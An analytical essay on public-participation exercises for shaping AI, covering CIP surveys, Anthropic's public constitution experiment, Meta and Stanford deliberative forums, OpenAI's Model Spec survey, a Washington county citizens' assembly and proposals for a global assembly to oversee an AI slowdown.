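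The Collective Intelligence Project's main public consultation is now Global Dialogues, a recurring international survey with an AI-assisted interface that asks people for their reasons as well as their opinions. *How the World Lives with AI*, which presents the project's index for 2025, reports that seven rounds reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. About 55% said they trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Two-thirds used AI for emotional support at least once a month. More people thought AI would make good jobs scarcer (55%) than easier to find (28%).

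In the index, 58% of respondents trusted chatbots more than elected representatives, but only 37% thought AI would make better decisions for them than the politicians who represent them. Many people, it seems, trust chatbots more than politicians but don't want chatbots to take politicians' place. *Democracy and AI*, a review the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) published the same year, gives 58% as the share who thought AI would make better decisions. This looks like a mistake, since that share was 38% in the sixth round and CIP described it as steady from round to round. The review also lists over 10,000 participants, well above the index's count.

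That sixth round, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, questioned more than a thousand people. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes tasks such as handling money, even if this makes it slower. This is one of the more informative findings because the question made people weigh the safeguard against speed. The usage figures are less reliable. CIP calls its sample globally representative, but people who complete an AI-assisted questionnaire online probably use AI more than their neighbours do, as OpenAI's grant teams would have predicted.

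### A constitution from a thousand Americans

CIP's project with Anthropic went further than a survey by using the public's answers to train a model. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, relies on a written set of principles called a constitution. A model produces two responses to a prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and many such choices guide further training. Changing the principles therefore changes the training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that ordinary people can understand and debate a list of principles far more easily than the choices of paid workers who rate a model's answers one by one.

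The sample of 1,002 American adults matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's tools could not do so. Pilot runs had produced poor data, so Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. They assumed this would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure suggests the screen could have excluded a large minority of people whom the technology will also affect.

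Participants used a version of Polis that required them to cast 30 votes before writing a statement of their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes per participant, not far above the 30-vote threshold.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that training on principles could not deliver, which left 275 statements. One of the proposals they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity". The technical reason was sound, because the model had no means of reporting anything. But a company might want the public's view on whether a chatbot should inform on its users, and this process had no way to include it.

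To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers ranked them by group-informed consensus. No score naturally separates what the public wants from what it doesn't, so they counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, found 95, and took the highest-ranked public statements until they had 95 as well. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723. Because the software had found two opinion groups, a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% support in each to reach that score, more than the 75 to 80% that assemblies usually require. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

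About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often listed bad behaviour to avoid. Participants mostly agreed with one another, and on the median statement the shares voting agree and disagree differed by 75 percentage points. But people easily agree on broad principles. Participants did not have to say what a chatbot should do when respect for the user conflicts with accuracy, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

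They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, from the data to the random seeds.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo score) | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

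The two models were equally capable, and the small difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The bias test, BBQ, uses questions that lack the information needed for an answer to check whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Raters also compared how harmful the models were, and the gap of 22 Elo points was just significant. The paper's text labels this score harmlessness but its results table labels it harmfulness, so it is unclear which model did better. The difference is small either way, since a gap of that size would mean winning about 53% of comparisons.

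The models did differ in how they answered. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public model refused political opinion questions more often, apparently because the members of the public who wrote its constitution wanted a chatbot that doesn't give opinions. As a result, its answers resembled those of Americans slightly less, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal.

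None of these tests measured whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the accessibility principles lowered disability bias, and chance is hard to rule out with only one model for each constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the separate concern that the process is a kind of majority rule. The 85% hurdle in two groups partly addresses this, because neither group could impose a principle that the other clearly rejected, but smaller minorities had no such protection. The researchers did not break down the votes by demographic group, for privacy and ethical reasons, so they cannot say whether, for example, disabled participants supported the principles about disability.

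### Meta's forums

Unlike participants in Anthropic's experiment, those in Meta's Community Forum on chatbots spoke to one another. Meta held the forum in October 2023, after earlier ones on climate misinformation and on bullying in virtual reality. It worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the forum as a Deliberative Poll. Democracy Technologies describes two online sessions, one on how chatbots should give guidance and advice, the other on how they should interact with people.

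The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Meta had selected. About a third expressed interest in the forum. YouGov invited 3,974 of them, of whom 1,545 took part, and assigned another 1,502 to a control group. Participants considered 38 proposals over a weekend in video discussions, where an automated moderator managed the speaking queue and nudged quiet people to talk. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives results for each country before and after the discussions.

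| Share of participants | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against using past conversations without telling the user | 42.6% → 56.9% | 49.4% → 62.1% | 36.2% → 47.2% | 35.7% → 51.8% |
| For using them if the user knows and can delete them | 77.4% → 83.4% | 78.2% → 81.4% | 74.6% → 87.8% | 67.3% → 78.0% |
| Want chatbots to be humanlike | 47.5% → 48.2% | 41.9% → 39.6% | 37.7% → 53.7% | 39.4% → 43.4% |
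| Think AI has a positive impact | 77.6% → 81.7% | 56.4% → 61.0% | 65.8% → 74.6% | 49.8% → 54.4% |

Opinion shifted most clearly against the secret use of past conversations. In the United States, opposition rose by 16 points. About six of those points came from undecided people, but support also fell by almost ten, so discussion seems to have changed some people's minds as well as helping others decide. Spanish participants moved strongly in favour of humanlike chatbots while German participants moved slightly against them, so it would be a mistake to treat "the public" as a single group.

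Participants repeatedly accepted a practice once the proposal added that the user would be informed. That condition is easy to support, because few people object to being told things. The question of how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine brought out a drawback of informing users, and opinion moved toward less frequent disclosure. The share of Americans who wanted a reminder with every response fell from 33.6% to 19%, and more came to prefer periodic reminders or a single notice at registration. No option won a majority in any country.

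To separate the effect of deliberating from the effects of news and time, a control group took both surveys without joining the discussions, and 1,108 of its members completed the second. The percentages in the table cover only participants and are not adjusted for changes in the control group. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls finished their second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to persuasion than people willing only to fill in a survey.

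Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and weight the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education. But 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the discussions. Seven months earlier, the survey that Huang and colleagues relied on had found that about the same share of Americans had heard of it. Use was growing quickly, but the forum probably still attracted more than its share of technology enthusiasts.

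A second forum on generative AI, held in October 2024, covered AI agents and drew participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta counts 887 participants, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) adds a control group of 1,033. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls, and preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones. They also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, which had divided the 2023 participants. Because the two forums involved entirely different countries and partly different questions, this difference is not evidence that opinion shifted over the year.

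In November 2025 the lab widened the format to six companies: Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted an agent to ask about their cultural preferences instead of guessing from their location or language. The results closely match those of CIP's sixth Global Dialogue, but the two are not fully independent, because CIP fed its findings into the forum and helped vet the briefing materials. Stanford has announced another forum, with more companies, for 2026.

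This method can also be used without companies setting the agenda. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran its own poll on how governments should regulate AI, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, they debated proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, which would regulate the companies themselves.

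## Have these exercises changed any decision about AI?

A few have led to small changes, which the AI companies chose themselves. OpenAI edited its rules for model behaviour after a survey, and Anthropic used one principle from its experiment with the public in a released model. Meta's forums are hard to connect to any particular product or policy. A county council in Washington State has promised to consider the recommendations of an assembly on AI.

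The influence of these exercises is hard to prove, because a company that does what the public asked may have planned to do it anyway. The best available evidence is usually a specific change that the company credits to public input. A general statement that the public "informed" its thinking is much weaker evidence, because nobody outside the company could show it to be false.

### Chwalisz's criticisms

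According to DemocracyNext, Chwalisz said in her Brussels talk that the companies running these exercises set the agenda and often leave key questions off it, that the results don't bind them, and that the process falls short of established democratic standards.

She is largely right about the agenda. OpenAI confined its grants to model behaviour, though one grant team, Ubuntu AI, went further and worked with African artists on a platform that would let developers train models on the artists' work and pay them for it. In a talk recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), Teddy Lee, a product manager on the OpenAI team that grew out of the grants, used a framework that separates four things people might want to democratise: the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. Governance matters most, he said, because whoever controls it can change the other three. A free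 version of ChatGPT, for example, lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to. By that reasoning, how a chatbot answers questions is a small part of what the public might want to decide.

The results were advisory, as OpenAI had told applicants from the start. Most citizens' assemblies are advisory too, which weakens the criticism. The important difference is that voters can remove a council that ignores an assembly, while ChatGPT's users can only switch to another chatbot.

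Chwalisz's criticism of process covers online-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people who know little about AI, and unclear impact. The criticism about exclusion is fair for Anthropic's experiment, which screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Meta's 2023 forum fares better because its participants deliberated and it had a control group, which few assemblies have. But it lasted only a weekend, and DemocracyNext's minimum is four days.

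She also asked whether such exercises can ever be real oversight or are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". Lee's reasons for seeking public input suggest a mixture. He said no small group can be trusted to make the best choices for everyone else, and models work better when people from different cultures help shape them. He also said public input builds trust, opens local markets and keeps models from crossing lines that would push legislators into "more severe action". OpenAI plainly hoped for legitimacy, and perhaps lighter regulation. The input can still be useful, since a company that wants people to trust its process has some reason to act on the results, but that incentive is weakest when the public asks for something expensive.

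Chwalisz concedes that the experiments are useful building blocks, and that seems right. OpenAI published the grant teams' code and reports, so a government can reuse the methods without asking the company to share any power.

### What followed at OpenAI

In April 2024 Lee said his team was building a system to collect public input and encode it in model behaviour, and was incorporating several of the grant prototypes into OpenAI's development and deployment processes. The clearest results since then concern the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In early 2025 OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader public input.

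The main documented change came that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it based on the disagreements. This is a specific change credited to public input, and it affected the rules for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

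The survey still gave participants only limited influence. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, chose to hold the survey and decided which disagreements to act on. Participants did not deliberate, although the grant teams had found that opinions on such questions were unstable. A new sentence in the Model Spec also changes a model only as far as training makes the model follow it. In early 2025 OpenAI said that its models followed the document significantly better than they had the previous May, but still had "significant room for growth".

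It is unclear whether the ten grants contributed to this. The survey had the same aim as the grants, but that is not evidence that any of the prototypes survived. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the grant programme, writes in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". Her complaint is about scale, so it is compatible with a few real edits to the Model Spec. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of AI, but such a general commitment is hard to check.

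### What followed at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic used one principle from the public constitution in Claude 3, the family of commercial models it released in March 2024. The Claude 3 model card says the company added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which it took from the Collective Constitutional AI research. The choice fits the public's emphasis on accessibility in the experiment, but Anthropic made that choice itself, and the principle is one of dozens.

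Anthropic did not repeat the exercise when it replaced the constitution. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the version published in January 2026, consulting the model and a few outside experts but not the public. Cost is an unlikely explanation, since she points out that in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Those interviews asked people how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, which is closer to market research than to helping write the rules.

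It makes some sense to draft such a document internally, because a thousand people voting on separate statements will not produce a coherent account of how a model should weigh one principle against another. But Anthropic could still have asked people to judge a draft. It could have put the hardest trade-offs to an assembly and explained where it disagreed with the answers.

Meta's follow-through is the hardest to trace. Landemore says its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, which preceded its forums on generative AI, drew nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. She treats the forums as proof that deliberation can work at a large scale, but calls the ones on AI "one-off pilots measuring sentiment". No Meta product feature or policy stands out as the clear result of a forum. Even if Meta's assistant told users when it drew on past conversations and let them delete those conversations,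 as participants in 2023 wanted, privacy law or competition from other chatbots could have led to the same feature. Meta could remove much of the doubt by publishing each forum's main findings with what it did about them and why.

### A county asks its residents

When a public authority commissions the process, the conflict of interest that worried Chwalisz largely goes away. In spring 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, convened residents chosen by lottery to advise on whether and how the county government should use AI. According to Sanford (2026) in *The Newsfeed*, the idea came partly from a series of articles that two local broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, had published the summer before. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* calls it the first US civic assembly on AI policy.

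Accounts of its size differ. The league's page says 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May, and The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, an editorial published beforehand, also put expected attendance at about 40. But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), published after the assembly had finished, gives 29, as does Sanford. The rest of the league's page describes the assembly as a future event, so 40 was probably the target. If 40 people did turn up, more than a quarter left before the end, which would weaken the assembly's claim to be representative of the county.

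Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the members worked for around 40 hours over three weekends. They discussed their shared values, heard from experts and compared policy approaches, then wrote 35 recommendations on themes including transparency, privacy, environmental impact and human oversight. Councilmembers told KNKX that they would take the recommendations seriously and consider adopting them into law.

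That promise to consider the recommendations does not itself change policy. But it comes from people who can pass the law in question and have to face voters afterwards, so it is worth more than a similar promise from a company. Which recommendations the council adopts will matter more than how many. Most councils would accept that the use of AI should be transparent, even without an assembly. Adopting a recommendation to give up a tool that county staff like, or to spend money on human review, would be much better evidence that the assembly had influenced the council.

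### Plans for a global process

Snohomish can make rules only for itself. In mid-2024 Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, held interviews and workshops on how citizens might influence AI governance globally. Its report, and the summary in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), set out five options:

- citizens review the proceedings of AI summits and scientific reports
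- an independent global assembly tries to influence policy through consensus reports and a "cultural wave"
- partner organisations hold local dialogues under a common framework, and a global report combines the findings
- digital platforms gather views on a large scale, with deliberate recruitment, and pass them to industry and policymakers
- an expert body pays for existing assemblies to take up AI questions, so that a standing assembly on climate might consider AI's environmental impact

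Using existing assemblies looks most practical because a standing climate assembly already has a government that expects to hear from it. An independent global assembly would have the most freedom to set its own agenda, but nobody would have to listen to it.

Connected by Data is the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the AI & Democracy Foundation. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, then published steps that the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, could take to include citizens. In September it began designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. The campaign is still seeking a place in the talks, so it is too early to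 tell whether it has affected them.

Landemore has wanted something larger for several years. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for governing AI through people chosen by lottery. Her August 2026 essay adds a timetable in case powerful AI arrives soon. AI models would first consult people through the companies' chatbots and draft a global constitution for AI within months. People would then test and improve the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace it. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for violating.

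She concedes that chatbot users are not representative of humanity and that the models are not neutral. She reports that The Economist compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models often had more extreme values than the average respondent. The plan relies most on the companies during the writing of the first draft, which tends to determine what everyone argues about later.

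### An assembly as witness to a slowdown

A month later Landemore and Tang proposed a more specific job for a global assembly, which was to help the world slow down frontier AI development. Their argument depends on several premises, and the later ones are weaker.

It begins by claiming that leaders of AI laboratories now want a slower pace. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours, and Elon Musk said he agreed with Amodei. These statements and pledges are unusually clear, though they do not yet amount to a slowdown.

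Landemore and Tang then argue that the companies cannot slow down on their own because Washington and Beijing each fear giving the other an advantage. American policy is strong evidence for this. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development.

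The central premise is that this race resembles Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for a hare. The example below uses made-up numbers for two countries, and each entry is the value to country A.

| | B slows down | B races |
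| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 3 |

If A believes that B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3. A should therefore slow down if *p* is above 75%, even if nobody forces it to. More players make this harder. If A had four rivals, each 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four would is only about 66%, so A would race.

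The conclusion depends on the 3 in the lower left. If A values winning alone at 5, racing is its better choice whatever B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that B had slowed down would then not persuade A to do the same. Judging by his remark, Trump seems much more likely to value winning alone at 5 than at 3. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that such a government has misjudged its own interests, because a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". They may be right, but someone would first have to change the government's mind, and a witness to other countries' restraint would not do that.

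If the race is a stag hunt, each side needs a way to verify that the others are holding back, and a witness they all believe. Landemore and Tang argue persuasively that the promised evaluators are not enough, because the labs would hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. The same objection applies to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding to coordinate safety testing. Austin notes that no government regulator backs it. The objection also applies to Landemore's own August plan, under which the companies' models would have run the opening consultation.

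The final premise is that the missing witness could be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments. Members chosen by lottery would have the advantage of having no company or career to protect, but they couldn't tell by themselves whether a laboratory had broken a promise. They would have to rely on technical inspectors, and a government that distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to trust an assembly repeating their findings. The assembly would also need access to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, and a way to recruit members in China whom Beijing had not picked.

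*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests a more promising division of labour, in which an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. An assembly could similarly decide how much risk is acceptable, which the laboratories now decide for themselves, and leave the measurements to inspectors.

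Even then, somebody would have to enforce the limits. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), published eight days before the joint essay, argued that voluntary pledges let an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang's model was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that set an end date for the chemicals destroying the ozone layer and so made companies replace them. A binding treaty is much closer to coercion than the joint essay's argument requires.

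Public support has not been enough to bring about a slowdown in AI. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The administration rejected a slowdown anyway, and at the end of September it had the companies' leaders sign a voluntary accord on self-regulation. An assembly could explain in much more detail than a poll what people want and what they would give up for it, but the government already knows broadly what they want.

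### Do assemblies do any better?

Citizens' assemblies struggle to meet the standard that Chwalisz sets for companies. Ireland's led to a constitutional change, but such results seem not to be typical, since Richard Youngs judges that Europe's assemblies would need a new phase to have far-reaching impact. The academic literature may also have given assemblies too much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls for a broader research agenda than lotteries and deliberation, and observes that these ideas have inspired AI companies to fund research. This is attractive to a company because it can pay for a better public discussion without giving up any power, whereas supporting a stronger regulator would mean giving some up.

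Supporters of assemblies usually reply that assemblies should be permanent and governments should be obliged to answer them. An assembly that meets once disbands after delivering its report, so nobody is responsible for following up. A standing council like the one in Ostbelgien can keep asking what happened to the report. A legal duty to respond makes a government give its reasons in public, although it can still reject the recommendations.

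Chwalisz's essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* also draws lessons from how the permanent Paris Citizens' Assembly drafts recommendations collaboratively. Working on a text with officials should reveal legal and budgetary problems while they can still be fixed, but officials may also talk members out of proposals they find inconvenient.

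A permanent assembly has another advantage for AI, where recommendations can go out of date quickly. About a year passed between the articles that helped prompt the Snohomish assembly and its 35 recommendations. A permanent assembly could have started on the question within weeks, though it would still have needed a council willing to act on what it recommended.
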